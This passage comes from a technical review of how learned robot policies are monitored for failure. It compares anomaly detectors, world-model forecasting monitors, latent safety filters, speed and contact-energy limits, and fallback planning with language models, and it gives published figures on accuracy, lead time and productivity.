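| Linear classifier, layer 8 | 0.811 | 164 steps | 6.51 |

The four weakest detectors have the longest leads. Even the classifier for layer 16 has a lead of 182 steps, although Mahato and Ren trained it to recognise only the last 20 steps. If they measured the lead from the first warning, as seems likely, many of the early warnings were probably unrelated to the failure. Studies should therefore report the number of warnings along with lead times.

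### Force readings after contact

A detector that reads force sensors can catch some failures much sooner than one that waits for the next policy call. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, tested one method on three industrial tasks: plugging a cable into an electric stove, driving screws into a battery housing, and polishing aluminium castings. Only the cabling robot used a learned policy, which ran at most five times per second. The detector received position, speed and force readings 500 times per second.

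The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a short window of readings and tries to reconstruct them. It learns only from normal runs, so it reconstructs unusual readings badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. The standard window covers 0.2 seconds, but a large enough error in the newest readings can trigger the alarm before the whole window is abnormal.

The team staged 14 kinds of failure. The table gives the nine that had a measurable delay between an operator's mark and the alarm.

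| Task | Failure | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Someone pushes the arm | 1.00 | 3 ms |
| Cabling | Misaligned plug | 0.98 | 31 ms |
| Cabling | Connector too small | 0.98 | 53 ms |
| Cabling | Connector in the wrong place | 0.78 | 180 ms |
| Screwing | Screwdriver misses the hole | 0.97 | 2 ms |
| Screwing | Blocked hole | 0.96 | 39 ms |
| Screwing | No thread in the hole | 0.84 | 92 ms |
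| Polishing | Someone pushes the arm | 0.93 | 182 ms |
| Polishing | Rigid obstacle on the surface | 0.71 | 6 ms |

The other five failures had a delay of zero, though for three of them, all polishing failures, the detector's AUROC was 0.14 to 0.37, worse than chance. Grambow and colleagues attribute some of the zeros to inconsistent labels and say that false alarms probably explain some of the very short delays.

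The operator marked each failure as it happened. A person typically needs about 0.2 seconds to react, longer than any delay in the table. Unless the operator anticipated the failures, the true delays could therefore be a few tenths of a second longer.

The delays are also optimistic because the team used failed runs to choose the best threshold for each type of failure. A threshold based only on normal runs worked much worse. For pushes during cabling, the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, fell from 99% to 54%. When the detector ran live, small changes in the robot's starting position also triggered false alarms.

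The short delays are still promising for slow assembly work. A plug moving at 20 mm/s travels about 1 mm in 53 ms and 3.6 mm in 180 ms, before the arm starts to brake. An extra 0.2 seconds would add 4 mm. The experiments did not test whether the connector would survive that.

### What the tests count as failure

Most failures in these tests would not hurt anyone or break anything by themselves. In the data from Podolinsky and colleagues, stalls, missed grasps and actions on the wrong object or target made up 54 to 72% of failures in each set of runs. On the real arm, missed grasps alone accounted for 57% of failures. Far fewer failures involved a knocked-over or dropped object, the category closest to physical damage.

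In five of the eight failed runs that Park and colleagues illustrate, the robot gets stuck or stops moving. Some also include a collision or a drop.

The failure times are also approximate. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label them, Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and Mahato and Ren used simple simulator rules and had not checked their labels by hand. ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, avoids such labels by training on a risk that rises steadily through every failed run.

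Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, define the onset of a failure as either the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a set share of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever comes first. The second rule works well for a robot that falls behind, but the first marks the onset only at the drop, when it is too late to tighten the grip. They train their detector on what happens after the onset, and it raises an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. Its AUROC of 0.991 with π0.5 is therefore evidence that it recognises failures under way, but little evidence that it can warn of them in advance.

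### Slow failures and fast ones

The detectors already seem fast enough for slow failures. When a robot approaches the wrong object or repeatedly misses its grasp, a detector usually has many policy calls in which to respond, and an arm can stop in a few tenths of a second. False alarms and new tasks are the main obstacles.

Slow failures that end in sudden harm, such as a badly gripped mug falling, are harder to catch in time. The detector has to recognise the bad grip before the mug falls, so its accuracy on stalls and wrong objects is a poor guide to whether it will. None of these studies reports lead times for drops alone.

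The tests provide almost no evidence that alarms fire in time for fast failures without an earlier mistake. At the call rates in the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 6 to 20 cm between policy calls, so it could hit a person who suddenly reached into its path before the detector had anything new to score.

A more useful test would score drops and collisions separately from stalls, and count an alarm only if it left the robot enough time to react and stop before contact or release. It would also need successful runs in similar situations, such as a firmly held mug or a hand that passes safely nearby, to show how often the detector would stop the robot unnecessarily.

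## Forecasting failure before the robot acts

A policy that outputs action chunks chooses its next motions before the arm carries them out. If a second model can predict the result of those motions, the robot can reject a bad chunk before executing it. The alarm then comes before the mistake, so the detection delay is negative.

Suppose an off-centre gripper will close on a cup in 0.5 s and tip it over. A monitor that predicts this in 22 ms raises its alarm about 0.48 s before the fingers close. The UR5 in the earlier safety-distance example needs 0.23 s to react and stop, so it would stop about 0.25 s before the fingers were due to close. If the alarm came only when the fingers touched the cup, the arm would keep pushing it for another 0.23 s.

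Most of these monitors use a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and the world model predicts how the planned actions will change those numbers. The monitors rarely generate future images, because doing so is much slower and most pixels are irrelevant to whether a grasp will hold.

### Checking a grasp before the fingers close

Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, describe a monitor that checks one kind of event, the closing of a gripper. It works in four steps:

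1. The monitor searches the upcoming chunk for the command that closes the gripper.
2. When that command is 15 frames (0.5 s) away, an encoder compresses recent images from three cameras into latent states.
3. A world model predicts the next 30 latent states, one frame at a time, from the planned actions. The forecast ends 0.5 s after the gripper would have closed.
4. A linear classifier converts the last predicted state into a failure probability. Above a threshold, the robot aborts the grasp.

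The world model learns from unlabelled recordings of the robot. Only the small classifier needs labelled grasps, about 250 attempts per task. The monitor uses the images and planned actions but nothing inside the policy, so it can run alongside any policy that outputs action chunks.

Zheng and colleagues tested it on a two-armed robot running ACT, a small policy that learns from demonstrations. The robot made 50 live attempts at each of four grasps. After an alarm, the robot paused for 5 s with the gripper open and then finished the chunk, which showed whether the grasp would have failed. The last column of the table gives the result for the same kind of classifier applied to the current latent state instead of the predicted one.

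| Grasp | Failed grasps flagged | Successful grasps flagged | AUROC with forecast | AUROC without forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.966 | 0.843 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.930 | 0.833 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.904 | 0.862 |

Across the four tasks, the monitor flagged 82 of 94 failed grasps (87%) and 13 of 106 successful ones (12%). Detectors that score only novelty did much worse at the same moment. On the box task, FAIL-Detect had an AUROC of 0.284, which means it usually gave failed grasps lower novelty scores than successful ones.

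The samples are so small that a monitor that missed one in eight failed box grasps would still have a 5% chance of flagging 22 in a row. The policy also failed in almost half of its attempts. If it failed in only 5% of them, as in the earlier examples, the monitor's error rates would give about 44 correct alarms and 117 false ones per 1,000 grasps.

A false alarm at this point is less disruptive than one that makes an operator reset the scene, because the robot hasn't touched anything yet. But ContactGuard can only abort an attempt, not choose a better grasp, and a policy that sees the same scene again may propose the same grasp. Zheng and colleagues leave recovery to future work.

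The 0.5 s warning is also measured from the closing command, but the gripper could bump the cup on its way in and knock it over before the check runs. If a new chunk schedules the closure less than 0.5 s ahead, the warning is shorter too.

### Scoring the present and the predicted future

ReAP, which Liu and colleagues developed, runs throughout the task rather than only after a particular event. Its detector scores a latent state computed from the current camera images. Its predictor uses that latent state and the first few actions of the proposed chunk to estimate the latent state after those actions. The detector's final layer then scores the predicted state as it would a real one. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

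The predictor and the detector catch partly different failures. In one simulated run, a mug tilted as the robot put it down, and the predictor raised an alarm before the detector did. In another, the gripper rotated too far during a grasp, and only the predictor responded. The detector did better when the failure was already visible, for example when an object had tipped over.

Liu and colleagues counted these alarms on LIBERO-10, using 150 test runs each for OpenVLA and π0. At one threshold setting, ReAP flagged 62 of OpenVLA's 75 failed runs, 17 of them through the predictor alone and 4 through the detector alone. It also flagged 21 of the 75 successful runs (28%). With π0, it flagged 51 of 60 failed runs, 4 of them through the predictor alone and 9 through the detector alone. It also flagged 3 of the 90 successful runs.

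The ReAP evaluation also compared alarms with failure onsets that a vision-language model had estimated from the recordings. Among the failures ReAP caught, alarms came before the onset by an average of 8.1% of the run with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so at 20 steps per second the average leads would be about 2.2 and 1.2 seconds. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the onset on average with both policies. Like SAFE's own timing results, these averages don't show how many alarms came in time.

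On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. The system only logged its alarms, so the experiments did not test whether stopping the robot would have helped.

### Does the forecast depend on the action?

Liu and colleagues found that the predictor does use the proposed action. They tested this because a monitor could score well without forecasting anything, by recognising situations in which the policy tends to fail. When they swapped the proposed action for one from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.764 to 0.665. When they retrained the predictor with every action set to zero, it reached only 0.603.

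It is less clear whether the predictor uses the action to foresee physical consequences. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so in this test the predictor looked only one step ahead, or 50 ms at 20 steps per second. Very little can happen to a mug in that time. Swapping the actions increased the error in the predicted latent state by only 7%. The action may be useful mainly because an odd motion suggests that the policy is going wrong, whatever the motion does to the scene.

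A test with π0 suggests the same thing. Liu and colleagues varied how far ahead the predictor forecast, from 1 action (50 ms) to 30 (1.5 s). Balanced accuracy stayed between 82.6% and 83.7%, and alarms came slightly later at the two longest settings. If the early warnings came from predicting what would physically happen, forecasting further ahead should give more warning, unless the longer forecasts lose enough accuracy to cancel the gain. ReAP's steadily rising training labels could also explain the early alarms, because they train the network to raise its score before anything has gone wrong.

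ContactGuard forecasts one second ahead, and the evidence for its forecast is somewhat better. Predicting failure from the forecast worked better than predicting it from the current images on all four grasps. A fairer baseline is a classifier that receives both the current images and the planned actions but has no world model. Compared with that baseline, the world model raised the AUROC by 0.085 for the cup and 0.097 for the pencil, but by less than 0.01 for the box and the towel. With 50 attempts per grasp, the smaller differences are probably noise.

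Zheng and colleagues also edited the planned actions while keeping the images fixed. When they inserted a chunk from a failed grasp into successful ones, the predicted failure probability rose in 64 to 94% of cases, depending on the task. They then replaced each chunk with its first action, repeated for the whole second. An arm that follows this plan never closes its gripper, so the classifier should have predicted failure every time, but in one of the four tasks the failure probability rose by an average of only 0.02. The labelled grasps presumably contained nothing like this motion.

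### Using the history of the task

The same image can mean different things at different stages of a task. A cube on the table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct after the robot has put it down. *Foresight* handles this by passing the whole sequence of predictions so far to a second network. The predictions come from V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model whose image encoder learned from internet video. The encoder stays fixed, and the part that predicts the effect of actions learns from recordings of the robot. The labels record only whether each run succeeded.

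The table shows results on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Long is another name for LIBERO-10. The "task alone" column gives the AUROC of a predictor whose only input is the task the robot is attempting, calculated from the published success rates.

| Benchmark | Runs | Average successful run | AUROC | AUROC from task alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 500 | 253 steps | 0.89 | 0.86 | 94% |
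| ManiSkill-Long | 319 | 1,484 steps | 0.84 | 0.67 | 80% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 400 | 8,557 steps | 0.76 | 0.50 | 78% |

On LIBERO-Long, the policy's success rate ranged from 2% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 100% for putting two groceries in a basket, so knowing the task is nearly enough to match the detector's AUROC. BEHAVIOR-1K is a much better test because the team collected 50 successes and 50 failures for each household task. The detector's AUROC of 0.76 there is therefore more impressive than its higher score on LIBERO-Long.

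On real robots, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across four policies, with 120 runs for each of three policies on a small ReactorX arm and 44 runs on a Franka arm. *Foresight* reports no lead times. In one example, the robot drops a book midway through the task, and the alarm comes before the run ends but not necessarily before the drop. *Foresight* also warns that its method may be too slow for tasks that need fast reactions.

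*HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a far smaller network that checks every action just before the robot executes it. Its inputs are the current image, the proposed action, the current subgoal and the most similar image from a memory of the task so far. The network estimates whether a failure will occur within five steps, without predicting the future scene. It was trained on 50,000 labelled steps from earlier runs. Each check adds about 12 ms.

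This verifier reached an AUROC of 0.847, or 0.791 without the remembered image. The five-step window worked better than a window of one step (0.712) or ten (0.831). At 20 steps per second, five steps last 0.25 s, barely longer than the UR5 needs to react and stop, so a failure early in the window would happen before the arm stopped.

HELM also acts on its alarms, which makes it a more direct test of whether forecasts are useful. When the verifier predicts a failure, the robot returns to an earlier state and tries again. On LIBERO-Long, the complete system raised OpenVLA's success rate from 58.4% to 81.5%. Without the verifier, the rate was 73.1%, so the verifier added about 8 percentage points. These tests were all in simulation, and the method assumes that the robot can undo its actions. When the robot had to continue from the damaged state, the success rate was 76.3%.

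### Filters that look beyond the next chunk

A safety filter replaces dangerous actions with safer ones. The newer filters combine a world model with reachability analysis, the method behind the backward reachable sets described earlier. For each latent state *z*, they learn a value

*V*(*z*) = min{ *ℓ*(*z*), max over actions of *V*(*z*′) }

where *ℓ*(*z*) is positive if the scene shows no failure and negative if it does, and *z*′ is the predicted next state. *V* is the lowest safety margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model.

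Suppose a robot is carrying a mug and the current margin is 0.8. The policy's next action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, while the safest alternative, slowing down, leads to one with a value of 0.3, so the current value is 0.3. The robot can still save the mug, but only if the filter rejects the policy's action.

The value covers everything that may follow, so the filter isn't limited to a single chunk. Training also produces a fallback safety policy that chooses the action with the highest value. The filter normally intervenes only when the policy's next action would bring the value close to zero, right at the estimated point of no return. If the world model is slightly too optimistic, the filter acts too late.

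### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

A world model's predictions are most likely to be too optimistic in situations absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), illustrate this with a simulated car and training data that contained no examples of the car entering a certain obstacle. When the car's planned path led into that obstacle, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

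Their filter, UNISafe, trains several copies of the prediction network and measures how much they disagree. It then replaces the margin with

min{ *ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*) }

where *u* is the disagreement, *ε* is a threshold set by conformal prediction on familiar recordings, and *κ* is a constant. When the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the margin turns negative, and the filter treats the unpredictable state as a failure. The robot steers away from such states in advance, just as it would from a collision.

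In simulation, a Franka arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The policy alone failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. An ordinary latent filter reduced this to 30% and UNISafe to 20%. UNISafe overrode the policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the latent filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. A version of UNISafe that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished.

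Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded motion sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. Fewer of them ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. But the team gives no guarantee for the complete system, because the conformal guarantee covers only how often the filter wrongly flags familiar predictions as unfamiliar.

Disagreement also misses uncertainty that the copies share. A fried egg may slide off a spatula or flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath, and the cameras may not show the oil. LUCID, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), plans for the worst plausible outcome in such cases. It searches a limited set of predictions around the world model's own for the one that leads to the lowest safety value. Conformal prediction sets the size of the set, and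 a second limit excludes states unlike anything in the training data.

The test of LUCID used a simulated arm that tilted one block so that a second slid onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot was not given their values. Each table cell gives the share of runs that failed, followed by the share that succeeded. The remaining runs were unfinished.

| What controls the arm | No filter | Ordinary filter | Worst case, uncalibrated | LUCID |
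|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 54%, 44% | 54%, 45% | 43%, 0% | 19%, 73% |
| Policy trained on demonstrations | 42%, 55% | 40%, 56% | 11%, 0% | 24%, 63% |
| Replayed human motions | 47%, 33% | 40%, 31% | 6%, 5% | 11%, 34% |

The ordinary filter hardly helped the two policies, because it relied on average outcomes and often intervened too late. The uncalibrated version instead planned for accidents that could not happen, and the policies never finished a task. LUCID largely avoided both problems, although more than half of the replayed motions ended unfinished. Replayed motions can't adapt after a filter changes their course, so a policy that keeps observing the scene is the more relevant test. On a real Franka arm, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

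### When the world model is confidently wrong

All of these filters depend on what the world model learned. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The copies of the network made similar predictions throughout the zone because they had all learned the same wrong speed, so UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed low and the car hit an obstacle.

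Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. If recent errors are large, their filter searches a wider region around the next predicted state and uses the lowest safety value it finds there. The errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away in time. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures than with earlier filters in a manipulation task and on hardware.

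This works well for persistent errors, such as those caused by a heavier load or a worn gripper. It is much less useful for sudden ones, because the filter can respond only after an error has occurred. If the first wrong prediction is that a wet glass will stay in the fingers, the error appears only once the glass is slipping. The filter starts cautiously, with the widest region it allows, but narrows the search as accurate predictions accumulate.

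The latent state may also leave out information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share the same latent state, in which case the filter must either stop both or let both continue. For example, a firmly held mug and a loosely held one could look identical to the cameras. More careful prediction could not tell the two apart, but a touch sensor might.

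Unfamiliar tasks weaken the simpler monitors too. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three, with thresholds set on successful runs of the new tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, close to the 66% of an ordinary novelty score. *Foresight* found that changing the policy can be just as harmful. A detector trained on π0.5's runs transferred well to ACT, with an AUROC of 0.94, but one trained on ACT's runs had an AUROC of 0.56 on π0.5. The team suspects that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes that ACT doesn't, and that a detector trained only on ACT classifies those recoveries as failures.

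### Events that aren't in the plan

An action chunk describes only what the robot will do, so ContactGuard's forecast doesn't account for a hand that comes into view just after the forecast is made. At 2 m/s, the hand can travel a metre in the half second before the gripper closes. The robot then depends on its next check, which has the same delays from the camera and the policy call. ReAP's detector can help because it scores new images without waiting for the policy, but it can respond only to what has already happened.

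If the hand is already visible, a world model could in principle use the last few frames to predict where it is going. The model would have to learn this from recordings that include people, and its prediction could still be wrong if the person changed direction. None of the experiments above put a person in the robot's path. Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe assumes no unknown disturbances or visual distractions, and they call for a separate monitor to detect when that assumption fails.

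HELM's tests included disturbances between subgoals, in which the simulator moved an object by up to 5 cm or switched the gripper's state. The complete system recovered in 54% of these runs, compared with 12% for OpenVLA alone. But each disturbance was instantaneous and left the robot time to replan, whereas a hand moving towards the gripper would not leave it that time.

Of these approaches, only planning for the worst case could cover a sudden reach before it begins. A filter that treated a reach as plausible whenever someone stood nearby would slow the robot or keep it at a distance, much as the separation formulas do. It would presumably interrupt work to the same extent.

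Even when nobody interferes, a short forecast can miss later failures. ContactGuard predicts only up to half a second after the gripper closes. It would miss a mug that tilts two seconds after an off-centre grasp, unless the poor grip is already recognisable in the predicted state and the training labels count it as a failure. Zheng and colleagues say that longer tasks would need repeated checks. For the mug, these would take place during the lift and the carry, when the robot is already holding something it could drop.

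## Protection when detection is too slow

If a hand suddenly enters a robot's path, a detector that needs half a second can't prevent the contact. An engineer can still protect the hand by limiting the robot's speed or force, so that contact before the alarm does no harm. Preparing the fallback in advance also helps, because the robot can then respond sooner after the alarm.

### The highest safe speed

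The earlier condition for a stop zone's radius also gives the highest safe speed at a given distance from a person. Setting the radius equal to that distance, *S*, and solving for the robot's speed gives

*v*_max = √( *v*_h² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*) ) − *aT* − *v*_h

Here *v*_h is the person's speed, *a* is the robot's deceleration, and *C* is a margin for sensing errors. *T* is the time before the robot starts to brake, including detection delay and reaction time.

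*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to choose paths on which the robot has to slow down less. The table applies the limit to a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, with a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m, all taken from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). One row uses that paper's reaction time of 0.15 s, and the others add a slower detector.

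| Time before braking | Person 1 m away | 1.5 m away | 2 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0.56 m/s | 1.02 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| 0.35 s | 0.19 m/s | 0.62 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.65 s | Must already be still | 0.16 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| 1.15 s | Must already be still | Must already be still | Must already be still |

The safe speed reaches zero when *T* = (*S* − *C*)/*v*_h, because the person then covers the whole gap before the robot starts to brake. At a separation of 1 m, this happens when *T* is 0.47 s. The activation-based detector in the earlier timing example could take 0.52 s, which is too slow to protect a person that close at any robot speed.

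Slow detection limits a robot's speed less around stationary objects. For a vase 10 cm away, with the same braking and no margin, adding half a second to the original 0.15 s cuts the safe speed from 0.43 to 0.15 m/s. Longer delays would reduce it further, but never to zero.

A laser scanner or a camera system that tracks people can enforce the speed limit instead of the learned detector. It can measure the distance directly, and its delay is then the relevant one. The learned detector can look for other problems, such as a bad grip.

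The standard limit can greatly reduce productivity. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot moving objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds next to a person whose movements they had recorded. With the standard limit, the robot completed 41 laps, or one every six minutes. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the two would come while the robot stopped, it completed 789 laps, or one every 19 seconds. Part of the gain came from letting the robot leave its planned path slightly, and it reached 93% of its target points instead of all of them.

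In a test of the faster controller with a real arm and a live person, the robot was sometimes still moving towards the person after the safety margin had been breached, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would presumably reduce productivity.

### Limiting the energy of a contact

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. In the spring model from the section on impacts, a collision puts an energy of ½*μv*² into the contact, where *μ* combines the masses of the robot and the body part. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. If the force must stay below *F*_max, the energy bound and the resulting speed are

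½*μv*² ≤ *F*_max²/2*k*

*v*_max = *F*_max/√(*μk*)

The formula doesn't include distance or reaction time, so a robot that stays below this speed can hit someone without any warning and still keep the first force peak within the limit. This is the only protection so far that works for the hard impacts described earlier, which are over in milliseconds.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) collects energy limits from the robot safety standard and from injury experiments. It compares each limit with the robot's kinetic energy, which is stricter than using the formula for a body part that can recoil. The table converts some of these limits into speeds for a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg.

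| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt part against a chest | 1.6 J | 0.89 m/s |
| Blunt part against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s |
| Edge against a free hand | 0.375 J | 0.43 m/s |
| Blunt part against a face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge against a clamped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The final draft of the 2025 robot standard also offers a simple alternative that treats contact as safe if the robot stays below 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed and that sharp parts can cause injuries. Even the 4 kg robot in the table would slightly exceed the limit for a face.

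Sharp objects are a particular problem for learned policies because the gripper may pick up almost anything. When the robot is holding scissors, its safe speed near a hand that could get trapped is about a fifth of what it would be with a blunt gripper. The engineer has to set the speed limit for the sharpest object the robot might hold, or trust another program to recognise what it is holding.

The energy limit covers only the first peak. If the motors keep pushing, they add energy, so the robot still has to detect the contact and release the pressure. Thumm and colleagues used a force sensor at the gripper for this, with a reaction time of up to 100 ms. This detection happens after contact and doesn't involve the policy.

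Similar precautions work for objects. A glass that slips from a gripper 5 cm above a table lands at 1 m/s, compared with 4.2 m/s for a fall from a worktop to the floor. Carrying the glass low, over a soft surface or with a firmer grip than necessary may prevent breakage without a detector.

### Verifying a way to stop before every motion

A robot can move faster than a fixed limit allows if its controller checks, before each small motion, that the robot could still stop safely afterwards. Thumm and colleagues built such a controller, called SARA shield. In each control cycle, which lasts 6 ms on their real robot, it does the following:

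1. It takes the next short piece of the intended motion and adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the end.
2. It calculates everywhere the robot and each part of the person's body could be during that time, allowing for tracking errors and for human movement at up to 1.6 m/s.
3. If the two regions overlap, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part, and compares the robot's energy with the limit for that kind of contact.
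4. If the check succeeds, the robot makes the motion. If it fails, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed in the previous cycle.

The robot starts at rest and never moves without a verified way to stop, so it always has one available. This holds regardless of the policy's quality. If a policy produced a wild swing towards someone's face, the shield would slow it without having to detect the failure.

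To compare the shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary robot. They then simulated the robot's movements alongside these recordings. The table shows how much of its motion the robot completed compared with a robot that had no protection.

| Method | Motion completed |
|---|---|
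| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, with every contact treated as a clamp | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

With SARA shield, a real robot working beside a person completed 93.7% of the motion, compared with 55.9% under a method that stops the robot at the last moment. The team also drove the robot into a force gauge set up to imitate five body parts, using four tool shapes, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

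The guarantee depends on assumptions that are much easier to meet in a laboratory than in a kitchen. The system has to measure the person's position to within a known error, which the team achieved with motion capture. It also needs a map of every surface the robot could trap someone against. The guarantee also holds only if the person doesn't push into a harmful contact and no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, although ISO 13855 uses 2 m/s for a reaching arm.

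In *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Liu and Althoff verify forces instead of energies. Their controller predicts the largest force that a hand could experience during a fail-safe manoeuvre. The limits are 220 N for the first peak and 140 N for sustained clamping. They fitted the prediction to 84 real collisions, but the clamping tests used only one person's hand. With hand tracking, the robot could move at full speed while the hand was less than a metre away. Without tracking, the robot stayed slow throughout because the controller had to allow for a collision at any moment.

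### When stopping is dangerous

Both controllers treat a stationary robot as safe. Liu and Althoff explicitly assume that a robot that isn't moving cannot actively cause harm. This is reasonable for an arm that is holding nothing in open space, but it fails in several ordinary situations. The fallbacks in the table are judgements about typical cases.

| Situation | Effect of stopping | Better fallback |
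|---|---|---|
| Arm pins a hand against a table | The arm may keep pressing | Release the pressure, then back away |
| Robot pours boiling water | The water keeps flowing | Turn the kettle upright, then stop |
| Robot holds a hot pan near a person | The pan stays within reach | Move it away and put it on a heatproof surface |
| Robot holds a heavy box above someone's feet | The box falls if the grip or power fails | Move it clear and lower it |
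| Humanoid stands on two legs | It falls if the stop cuts its power | Keep balancing, then sit or kneel |

A humanoid is the clearest example of a robot that can't be stopped safely just by cutting its power. An arm bolted to a table can stay still without power because brakes hold its joints, but a standing humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. It therefore has to lower itself before the power is cut. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

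A verified controller could in principle end each manoeuvre in another safe state, for example with the kettle upright or the humanoid kneeling. But those manoeuvres take longer than braking and require more knowledge of the scene, so they may come too late if the robot starts planning them only after the alarm.

### Keeping several fallbacks open

Large language models can choose sensible fallbacks in situations nobody planned for, but they take seconds to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a method for keeping a drone safe while it waits for the model's response.

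About 19 times per second, a check running on the drone's computer turns the objects in the camera image into a text description and compares it with descriptions from normal flights. If none is similar, the check raises an alarm, and a language model then decides whether the situation is dangerous and which fallback to use.

Meanwhile, a planner controls the motion. During normal flight, it keeps at least one fallback within reach. After an alarm, it searches for a single path from which the drone can still reach every available fallback when the language model's allotted time ends. In practice, the drone usually slows down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback by a fixed deadline, as long as the model answers within its allotted time.

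In 500 simulated deliveries where the drone might have to land in a car park or a field instead of at its destination, AESOP always reached the fallback the model chose. An earlier planner that ignored the model's delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after detecting the danger reached it in 15%.

The simulation allowed 1.5 s for an answer. On the real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 s on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 s when they reasoned step by step. Newer models may be faster, but the guarantee no longer applies if an answer is late.

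The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the choice is correct. In a test on written descriptions of unusual flight situations, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones and 89% of the dangerous ones, so the drone would have flown on in the other 11% of dangerous situations.

A robot arm can often keep its options available by pausing. When pausing isn't enough, the arm could move in a way that preserves them. For example, a robot carrying soup past a person could keep the bowl level and above the table, so that it could either continue or put the bowl down once the detector returned a result.

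### Working out dangers before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm occurs. While the robot is working normally, a vision-language model looks for places suitable for a fallback, such as an empty flat roof for a drone. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and the system stores both the places and the dangers.

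After an alarm, a small text model measures how closely the objects near each point match the listed dangers, and a planner finds a path to one of the stored places. The matching can detect dangerous combinations of harmless things. For example, the robot keeps away from a person on a ladder because the combination closely matches "worker injury", even though a person and a ladder are each familiar to it.

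The table gives average times from tests on a real drone.

| Step | When it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible fallback locations | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List dangers | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the danger check | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check for dangers | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a safe path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

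The early steps would take 13 to 27 s if run one after another, so preparing them in advance saves most of the time. The remaining 1.3 s is still long for a moving arm. At 0.25 m/s, a gripper would travel 32 cm before the new path was ready. The arm would have to pause first or also keep a recently calculated retreat path ready.

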